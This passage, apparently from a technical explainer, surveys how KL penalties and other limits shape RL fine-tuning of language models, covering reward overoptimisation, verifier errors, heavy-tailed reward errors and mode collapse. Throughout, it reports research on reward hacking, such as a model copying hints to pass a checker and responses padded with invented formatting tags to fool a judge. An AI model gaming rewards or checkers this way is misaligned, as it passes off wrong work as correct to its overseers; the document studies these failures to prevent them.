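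Limiting the number of updates can have the same effect as a KL penalty. Suppose each update multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After $t$ updates from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{t\eta r}$, which is the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1/(t\eta)$. For example, twenty updates with $\eta=0.05$ match a penalty of strength 1. Real updates are less uniform, and a policy that trains for long enough will not stay close to its starting point.

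A model moves less in a given number of steps when the learning rate is small. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, along with varied training data and the robustness of large models, for the fairly low divergence of SimPO's policies from their starting models. Çağatan and Akgün tested the effect of the learning rate more directly by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with reinforcement learning and an entropy bonus. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, their one-billion-parameter model soon overoptimised, or hacked the reward. At $10^{-7}$, it trained stably and beat its starting model. It did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the lower learning rate was responsible.

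Clipping limits each update, but the changes can accumulate. Proximal policy optimisation, the standard algorithm for training on human feedback, stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it is a set fraction, often 20%, above its value under the policy that generated the sample. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit is then measured from the new probability. A token could become about 6 times as likely after ten batches and 9,000 times after fifty.

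Recent recipes for training agents put more effort into this kind of limit. Lambert explains that long tasks may finish after the model's weights have changed, and that the software that generates responses can compute slightly different probabilities from the training software. In his team's TMax runs, training became less stable when tasks took more than ten turns, and the problem didn't appear below five turns. The training recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models discard the gradient from tokens whose probabilities under the two programs differ too much. This keeps the data relevant to the current policy but doesn't keep the policy near the starting model.

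Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used LoRA to train a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human preferences, with three runs for each type of penalty. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 48.2% with no penalty, 46.7% with the usual log-ratio penalty at $\beta=0.02$, and 47.5% when they set negative log-ratios to zero. The standard errors were at most 0.2 points.

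The penalty did keep the model closer to the reference. By step 180, the divergence was about six times as large without it. The three-term estimate, which Sun and colleagues subtracted from the reward, also let the divergence rise quickly, as expected of a term that exerts almost no pull near the reference. Win rates peaked at a moderate divergence and then fell, and the main comparison used models from step 100, around the peak. Early stopping may therefore have contributed as much to the results as low-rank adaptation. Sun and colleagues lacked the resources to fine-tune all the weights without a penalty, so they could not separate the two effects.

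They also measured the share of correct facts in biographies the models wrote. It was 39.7% before reinforcement learning, 39.4% after low-rank training with a penalty and 38.4% after low-rank training without one. A public model from another team, which had all its weights trained with a penalty, scored 34.5%. The low-rank restriction seems to have mattered more than the penalty, though the public model's training differed in other ways.

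Training on the model's own samples also tends to keep it close. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, in various wordings. Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions produces a policy whose KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln 5$, or 1.61. No other policy that always answers correctly is closer. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model to always give one correct answer written by someone else, and the starting model gave that answer a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 6.91.

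Lambert's lecture reports evidence for this from *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues. Among policies that solved a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the original model. A model's divergence from the original, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its old skills it forgot, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Training on the model's own samples accounted for all of reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning, and lowering the probability of bad responses had no visible effect.

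The lecture also describes a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on directions such as "north" and tested it on "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. Both studies concern where the training responses come from and how far the model moves, not the effect of adding a KL penalty.

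### When the penalty adds something

Çağatan and Akgün's experiments with larger models make the clearest case for the penalty. They in effect compare two shrinkage targets, using the same optimiser for both. Some runs subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, which pulls the model toward its starting point, and others added an entropy bonus, which pulls it toward a uniform distribution. At 2.8 billion parameters, the KL-penalised runs were stable and effective at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Every run with an entropy bonus overoptimised and failed to beat the starting model, even at a learning rate twenty times smaller.

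A small learning rate was therefore not enough to replace the reference at that size. The pattern was not consistent, since the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably with an entropy bonus at $10^{-7}$. Çağatan and Akgün also ran each setting only once. But their experiments did test the situation the penalty was designed for, in which the reward model is an imperfect estimate and the policy can write whatever scores well.

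Sun and colleagues' short, low-rank runs also used a learned reward, but the penalty did not raise the win rate. With checkable rewards, the penalty mostly helps with stability, and TMax's developers decided that this was not worth the lost reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that when a checker makes mistakes, a penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty keeps exploitation of those mistakes rare only if the reference model rarely exploits them.

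The penalty preserves old skills without targeting particular ones. A developer who knows which abilities matter can include prompts that exercise them, as the multi-agent recipe does. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, criticise penalties on token probabilities because they treat "Hi there" as closer to "Hit there" than to "Good morning to you". They instead penalise differences between the two models' internal representations, which they expect to reflect meaning better.

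Few experiments compare runs with and without a penalty at the same final distance from the starting model, which is necessary to separate the penalty's effect from that of other limits on how far the model moves. Even that comparison might not be enough, because Ackermann and colleagues' tests of resets suggest that the path a policy takes during training matters as well as where it ends up.

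## Reward hacking: random error, systematic error and distance from the reference

If a developer collected a fresh set of comparisons from the same people and trained another reward model, some of the first model's errors would be replaced by different ones. These random errors depend on which responses people happened to compare and how consistent their judgements were. Other errors would recur every time. For example, people who can't check a claim may prefer the reply that sounds more confident, and every reward model trained on their choices will then overrate confident replies. Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but not this systematic error.

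Shrinkage theory covers only random error. The James–Stein guarantee assumes that each measurement is centred on the true value, so the errors would average out over many draws of the data. Reward hacking can come from either random or systematic error, because the policy trains against one fixed reward model, and training raises the probability of any response that the reward model overrates.

Suppose an honest reply is truly one point better than a flattering one, but people's choices favour the flattering reply by one point. The reference policy gives the honest reply 80% of the time. With unlimited comparisons the reward model has no random error, and it scores the honest reply exactly one point lower. The best penalised policy gives the honest reply 60% of the time at $\beta=1$, 35% at $\beta=0.5$ and almost never at $\beta=0.1$. No penalty strength raises this above the original 80%.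 If people's choices had matched the true difference, the policy at $\beta=1$ would have given the honest reply 92% of the time. At $\beta=1$ the log-odds move by one unit in both cases, but only in the second do they move towards the honest reply.

### When a checker accepts wrong answers

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published in September 2026, works out what a KL penalty can guarantee against a systematic error. In its setup, an automatic checker accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, which the paper calls hacks. Accepted responses earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

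If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient of the penalised objective, the objective never falls. The penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, therefore can't exceed the rise in the acceptance rate. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of a hack to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the checker accepts 70% of responses at the start, the acceptance rate can rise by at most 0.3. With $\beta=10$, the divergence is then at most 0.03 and the probability of a hack can change by at most 12 percentage points. With $\beta=1$, the limit is 39 points. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it sets no limit.

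The bound applies equally to increases and decreases, and the paper proves that no method using only the checker's verdicts can do better in general. In a second world where the correct responses and the hacks have swapped places, the checker would return the same verdicts, so training with the same reference policy would make the same updates. An update that makes hacks rarer in the first world would therefore make correct responses rarer in the second. A developer who has good reason to think that the reference policy favors correct responses can rule out the second world, but that reason has to come from outside the training run.

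In the paper's experiment, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with two others according to a table, to give a twelve-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the checker with a wrong answer. After supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, the model answered 30.5% of test prompts correctly and hacked 39.1%. Twenty rounds of reinforcement learning without a penalty raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4% and lowered correctness to 2.2%, averaged over five seeds.

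These runs had no KL penalty, but we can calculate what the best penalised policy would do. Correct responses and hacks earn equal rewards, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference policy for every value of $\beta$. With a weak penalty, the checker would accept nearly every answer. If we treat all the prompts alike, about 44% of the answers would be correct and 56% would be hacks, which is far better than 2.2% correct but still more hacking than before training.

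Without a penalty, the more common of two equally rewarded responses can crowd out the other, because the policy generates it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. This happens in the paper's simplest example, which has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. Real networks share weights between responses, so starting frequencies alone don't determine the outcome. They still mattered in simulations where the checker initially accepted two thirds of responses. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted responses at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A starting model that rarely hacks is therefore an advantage even without a penalty.

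Information about which accepted answers were wrong did fix the digit task. The researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, and pushed the policy away from the hacks they found, and correctness reached 95.2%.

### The 2022 scaling laws

The best-known measurements of how reward hacking grows with distance are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality at many points in training would have required a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the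 gold model.

The experiment measures only how badly a proxy copies the gold model, which leaves out some of the errors that matter in practice. The labels contain no noise, and the gold model's own biases don't count as errors because that model defines true quality.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

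$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Taken at face value, the best-of-$n$ curve loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10.

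Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, but one pass through four times as many comparisons gave a much higher one. This suggests that much of the proxies' error was random error from the limited sample. A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than the smaller policy, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

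Gao and colleagues also compared runs with and without a KL penalty at the same distance from the starting policy, which most later experiments do not do. The gold score depended only on that distance, so the penalty affected true quality much as stopping early would. At a given distance, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

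They then considered whether plain noise could produce these curves. Suppose a response's proxy score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Its expected true quality is then

$$\text{average quality}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}\times(\text{score}-\text{average score}).$$

The fraction is the shrinkage factor $A/(A+1)$ from the Bayesian version of James–Stein, with the noise variance no longer fixed at 1. If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores four points above average is probably two points better than average. Under this formula, a developer should discount high scores, but a higher score still always means higher expected quality. The gold scores fell as the proxy scores rose, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

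Later work extended the curve to methods without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. They found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted DPO-style training, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the objective for response length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. DPO's loss includes a reference policy, so having one does not prevent quality from peaking and then falling. It is harder to judge from final win rates, such as those Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO and DPO, whether losses without a reference do worse, because these rates don't show whether quality was higher earlier in training.

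### How a rare, overrated response can win

Suppose the reference policy gives some response one time in a million, and the reward model badly overrates it. Raising its probability to 1% and scaling down everything else in proportion costs

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\ln 0.99\approx 0.092-0.010=0.082$$

nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.0082, so the change increases the penalised objective if the response's estimated reward is more than 0.82 above the average. With $\beta=1$ it has to be 8.2 above. Making the response a thousand times rarer raises the cost only to 0.151. (The chi-squared penalty charges about 50 for the original change.)

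*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns this kind of calculation into a theorem about the tails of the distribution of estimated reward for responses from the reference policy. The distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The table compares a heavy tail, where this probability is $1/t^2$, with an exponential tail, where it is $e^{-t}$. In each row, the fine-tuned policy produces responses scoring above $t$ with a total probability of $5/t$, which adds at least five points to the expected reward.

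| Level $t$ | Probability of responses above $t$ | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.26 | 4.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005 | 5.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00007 | 5.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain five points, or five hundred, while its KL divergence from the reference stays arbitrarily close to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality has a light tail, these policies are no better than the reference, because the share of responses on which they differ from it shrinks toward zero. They named the result after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With the exponential tail, the divergence needed to gain five points stays near five, so a penalty with $\beta$ well above 1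 outweighs the gain.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together as training continued. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a chosen value, as Ziegler's controller does. A policy can then raise its expected reward by making its hacks more extreme, and keep the divergence fixed by hacking less often or lowering the quality of its other responses. They argue that lower quality is less of a disadvantage to the policy once the reward is already large.

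A limit on the reward rules out the theorem's extreme case, since a checker that awards at most 1 can't give a bad answer a million points. Hacking can still take over, as the digit task shows. Limits can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would teach it to ignore the largest gains and losses.

### Light-tailed, independent errors

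Penalised training works when true quality and error are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality also has no upper limit and the reward has a continuous distribution, the best penalised policy's true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

Suppose that under the reference policy, true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The best penalised policy raises the average of each by $1/\beta$, at a divergence of $1/\beta^2$. With $\beta=0.5$, the proxy reward rises by 4 and true quality by 2, at a divergence of 4. With $\beta=0.25$, the proxy reward rises by 8 and true quality by 4, at a divergence of 16. Half the gain in proxy reward is error at every setting, which matches the shrinkage formula. But true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so a developer who cared only about true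 quality would weaken it as far as possible.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were roughly normal, and so were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens could fit either a light or a heavy tail.

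Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for sequences that Starling overrated. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, more than 160 times the divergence required for the one-in-a-million response. It would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The exploits they found would therefore give a penalised policy too little reward to justify the divergence. A stronger search might find better ones, and newer reward models may behave differently.

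Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 get noisy scores, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. All other responses get exactly the right score. About one response in 800 then scores above 6 because of error, and about one in a billion does so because its quality is above 6. Selecting for even higher scores still nearly always yields responses with a quality of at most 1, even though the reward model is right on average at every level of quality.

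Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence between error and quality probably explains the falling curves from 2022. The features that earn a false reward, such as padding or false confidence, may also make a response worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. If errors and quality are related, as seems likely, the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has.

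### Runs with and without the penalty

The image-generator experiments by He and colleagues include runs with no penalty, which show what the fixed penalty contributed. All the trained models in the table used the same algorithm and, within each task, the same number of steps. PickScore, the aesthetic score and HPSv3 all come from models of image quality that were not used to train these versions.

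| Task | Training | Proxy reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 |
| Text | $\beta=0$ | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 4.88 |
| Text | $\beta=0.01$ | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 5.08 |
| Scenes | None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 |
| Scenes | $\beta=0$ | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 4.91 |
| Scenes | $\beta=0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 5.15 |

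Without the penalty, the proxy reward rose further, but all three quality scores fell below the original model's, and He and colleagues describe the images as noisy with blurred backgrounds. With the penalty, all three scores finished slightly above the original's. But the penalised model had also moved less after the same number of steps, and the table doesn't show how the unpenalised model would have scored if training had stopped at a proxy reward of 0.86. The results are therefore compatible with a penalty that acts like early stopping.

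In the counting task, where the proxy was closer to what the researchers wanted, the penalty mostly reduced accuracy. Accuracy on one to nine objects was 77% with no penalty and 56% with $\beta=0.01$. On the unseen prompts for ten objects, it was almost the same, at 28% without the penalty and 27% with it.

The runs in the table omit a normalisation step that GRPO usually includes, which divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. When several images have nearly identical rewards, this division turns tiny differences, which may be only noise, into strong training signals. Adding the step back to the unpenalised runs lowered HPSv3 from 8.32 to 8.11 for text and from 6.91 to 6.73 for scenes. Random error in the reward therefore did some damage here, but much less than removing the penalty did.

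Ackermann and colleagues ran a cleaner test on language models by keeping the task fixed and changing how reliable the reward was. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the answer and its format. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems the trained models solved. Results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations.

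| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, training without the penalty destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems, while training with it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 55.5%. In the smaller model's unpenalised runs, Ackermann and colleagues saw responses full of extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which led the judge to score them too highly. The penalty's advantage at that size was only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Even at its best,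 the penalty didn't make up for a bad reward, since 55.5% is well below the 72.9% reached with the program and no penalty.

Gradient regularisation, the method in the last row, needs no reference policy. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective, which steers training toward regions where the reward is flatter. The program estimates the extra term by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

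It also did best on the AlpacaFarm instructions, where the reward was a learned model. The table gives win rates in percent for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped these runs early, based on the win rate during training. The KL penalty therefore added four to nine points beyond what early stopping achieved, which doesn't fit the 2022 finding that the two are equivalent. They tuned the penalty's strength separately for each size, which gave the penalized runs some advantage over runs that had nothing to tune. Win rates also depend heavily on the accuracy of the reward model and the quality of the starting model, and only the middle size had repeated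 runs with new versions of both. The improvement at all three sizes is evidence that the penalty does more than stop training early, but it isn't conclusive.

In another experiment on harder mathematics problems, the reward was accurate, but training without regularisation still went wrong, though less badly. On the kinds of question the starting model rarely solved, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest questions held up. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hard questions reached 16.2%. This comparison did not include a KL-penalised run.

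Like a KL penalty, gradient regularisation can't identify systematic error. A reward model may overrate a broad, flat region of bad responses, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then encourage hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives the extreme case of a checker that accepts every answer. The reward is then flat, so its gradient is zero and the method changes nothing, however many answers are wrong. In the same paper's simulations with a small neural network, hacks became more common both with gradient regularisation and with no correction, and only the audits made them rarer.

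## Diversity of responses

Ziegler et al. and Rafailov et al. both gave diversity as one reason for including a KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* guarantees that no response drops to zero probability. This does little for diversity, because a policy that gives the same response 99.99% of the time can still satisfy the guarantee. The variety users see depends on how the policy divides its probability among the good responses.

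### What the objective asks for

GX-Chen and colleagues base their argument on the ratio of two responses' probabilities. Under the best penalised policy, this is the reference policy's ratio multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. If the reference policy favours one correct answer over another by 2 to 1 and both earn the same reward, the best penalised policy keeps that ratio at every $\beta$, so the rarer answer neither becomes as likely as the other nor disappears.

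Small differences in reward can greatly change the ratio between two responses' probabilities. With $\beta=0.01$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, in favour of the higher-reward response. If that response was twice as likely as the other under the reference model, it becomes about 44,000 times as likely. If it was half as likely, it becomes about 11,000 times as likely. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap multiplies the ratio by more than $10^{43}$. Learned reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, and a gap of 0.1 may be just noise. Solving the penalised problem exactly could therefore produce a model that gives one response almost every time.

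Some value of $\beta$ may make two responses equally likely. In one simulation, a response with a reward of 0.75 was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy as a response with a reward of 1. The two become equally likely at $\beta\approx 0.13$, and the trained policy did switch its preference between 0.15 and 0.10. But their probabilities stay within a factor of two of each other only when $\beta$ is between about 0.10 and 0.21, and with many good responses no single value will make them all equally likely.

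### Correcting the reward

Since the ratio depends on the rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good response and picks an anchor $z$, the good response that is most likely under the reference policy. Every response $y$ at or above the threshold then earns

$$r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

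and the others keep their original rewards. Suppose two correct answers both earn 1, the reference prefers one of them by 2 to 1, and $\beta=0.1$. The rarer answer's reward rises to $1+0.1\ln 2\approx 1.07$, which is just enough to make the two equally likely at the optimum. All responses above the threshold end up with the same probability, and the ones below it keep their usual pull toward the reference.

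The method ignores differences in quality above the threshold. It also gives the largest bonuses to the good responses that are least likely under the reference model, which could include correct answers in very odd wording.

In a simple test, Qwen2.5-3B was asked for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and every valid answer earned the same reward. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs came to give a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Many of the MARA runs gave the two numbers about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

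They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it with a different reward model on creative questions. The table includes the average number of distinct kinds of answer among ten responses (standard error about 0.25).

| Training | Test reward | Distinct answers in ten | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
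| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with forward KL gave the highest reward and the most distinct answers, but the difference in distinct answers is only about twice its standard error. Every trained model was less diverse than the starting model by the semantic measure, which compares the meanings of whole responses. In a third test, on designing drug-like molecules, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but these were no more varied in structure.

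### Why training can collapse further than the objective asks

The experiment with the answers 1 and 2 doesn't quite fit the theory. Both answers earned the same reward, so the best penalised policy would have kept them in the starting model's proportions. Most runs instead dropped one answer.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training itself can do this. Suppose each possible outcome has its own adjustable score, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and its reward exceeds the current average by $a_i$, then

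$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

When two outcomes have equal rewards above the average, training favors the more common one. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20%, and a wrong answer 40%. Solving the training equations shows that the ratio of A to B grows from 2 to 1 at the start to about 3 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90%, 8 to 1 at 99%, and 23 to 1 at 99.9%. With equal rewards, this growth slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because the advantage of a correct answer (its reward minus the average) shrinks toward zero. Sinha and colleagues instead describe the growth as exponential.

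A KL penalty opposes this drift, since the optimum under the penalty still has a ratio of 2 to 1. But the pull is proportional to $\beta$, so if the penalty is weak, training can stop long before the ratio recovers. Sampling also makes recovery harder, because a solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of batches of 16 responses. Programs usually estimate the penalty from the same batches, so it exerts no direct pull on a solution that the policy has stopped giving.

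A network may also be unable to represent the best penalised policy. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, then as $\beta$ goes to zero, that policy approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. At exactly zero, this filtered policy and one that repeats a single correct answer score equally well. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first and last symbols match. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first symbol directly when choosing the last.

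At $\beta=0.2$, the best restricted model that training found gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At $\beta=0.1$, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The filtered reference policy gives about half its probability to the six other correct sequences. The restricted model could have stayed much closer to that policy, but its closest version by forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, so keeping diversity in this example would have meant accepting mostly wrong answers. The paper reports that even a model able to represent the filtered policy collapsed when $\beta$ was small enough, because the steep early gains in correctness pushed training toward a few sequences.

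Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the batch. Suppose outcomes A and B are both correct and each has a reward of 1. If A appears eight times in a batch of 16 and B four times, A's reward becomes 2 and B's becomes 4. In their simple model, the probability of each outcome then becomes proportional to its original reward, so A and B become equally likely. This suits rewards of 0 and 1, but with graded rewards the policy can produce mostly low-reward outcomes. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the policy produces the best outcome only 9% of the time.

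One test of inverse probability scaling used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions that repeated sampling found. GRPO found 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the 3D structures and 10% of the Boolean rules. With inverse probability scaling, the figures were 44%, 90% and 61%. All the methods had a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, so the penalty had not been enough to keep GRPO's solutions varied. The 44% for causal graphs was the best result from 15 combinations of batch size and a cap on the scaling, and the worst was 18%.

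Their chemistry results may also overstate the advantage of inverse scaling. In 5,000 evaluations on one task, the standard algorithm found about one good molecule, while inverse scaling found 1,478. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran the standard algorithm on a version of this task, it found a hundred good molecules in only about 1,400 evaluations.

### What removing the penalty costs

To find out whether a model has lost correct solutions, researchers have to decide when two solutions differ. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (October 2026), d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues leave this to a program. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task:

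- colouring a graph;
- combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown);
- writing short Python programs;
- solving algebra problems by different steps (MathIR);
- choosing ingredients that meet nutritional limits (PantryPlan).

A checker determines whether each response is correct and which solution it uses, so a change of wording doesn't count as a new solution.

Counting distinct correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts would reward accuracy as well as variety. D'Aliberti and colleagues instead calculate the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt use different solutions. If a share $q_c$ of the correct responses uses solution $c$, this is

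$$1-\sum_c q_c^2.$$

The score is 0 if the model always uses one solution and 0.5 if it divides its correct responses evenly between two. A 2-to-1 split scores 0.44.

By this measure, a model can be highly accurate but show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, answered 128 graph problems correctly on all eight attempts, but 95% of the pairs of correct answers to the same problem were identical. Across the first three difficulty levels, seven commercial models answered 99% of questions correctly and had an average diversity of 0.23. The most varied open model with fewer than two billion parameters had a diversity of 0.57 but answered only 27% of questions correctly.

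The researchers then trained three small open models, of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 384 problems per task and tested them on 128 others. They ran five seeds of each main configuration. Without a penalty, Qwen2.5-3B's diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, covering five tasks and three training algorithms. It solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

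The experiments measured the effect of the penalty on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with $\beta$ set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The table compares the strongest penalty with no penalty and with replay, a method that trains on stored solutions. Pass@8 is the probability that at least one of eight attempts is correct. The pass@8 figures without a penalty are averages over only two runs.

| Task | Training | Diversity | Pass@8 |
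|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | No penalty | 0.000 | 0.531 |
| PantryPlan | $\beta=0.3$ | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | No penalty | 0.000 | 0.460 |
| MathIR | $\beta=0.3$ | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

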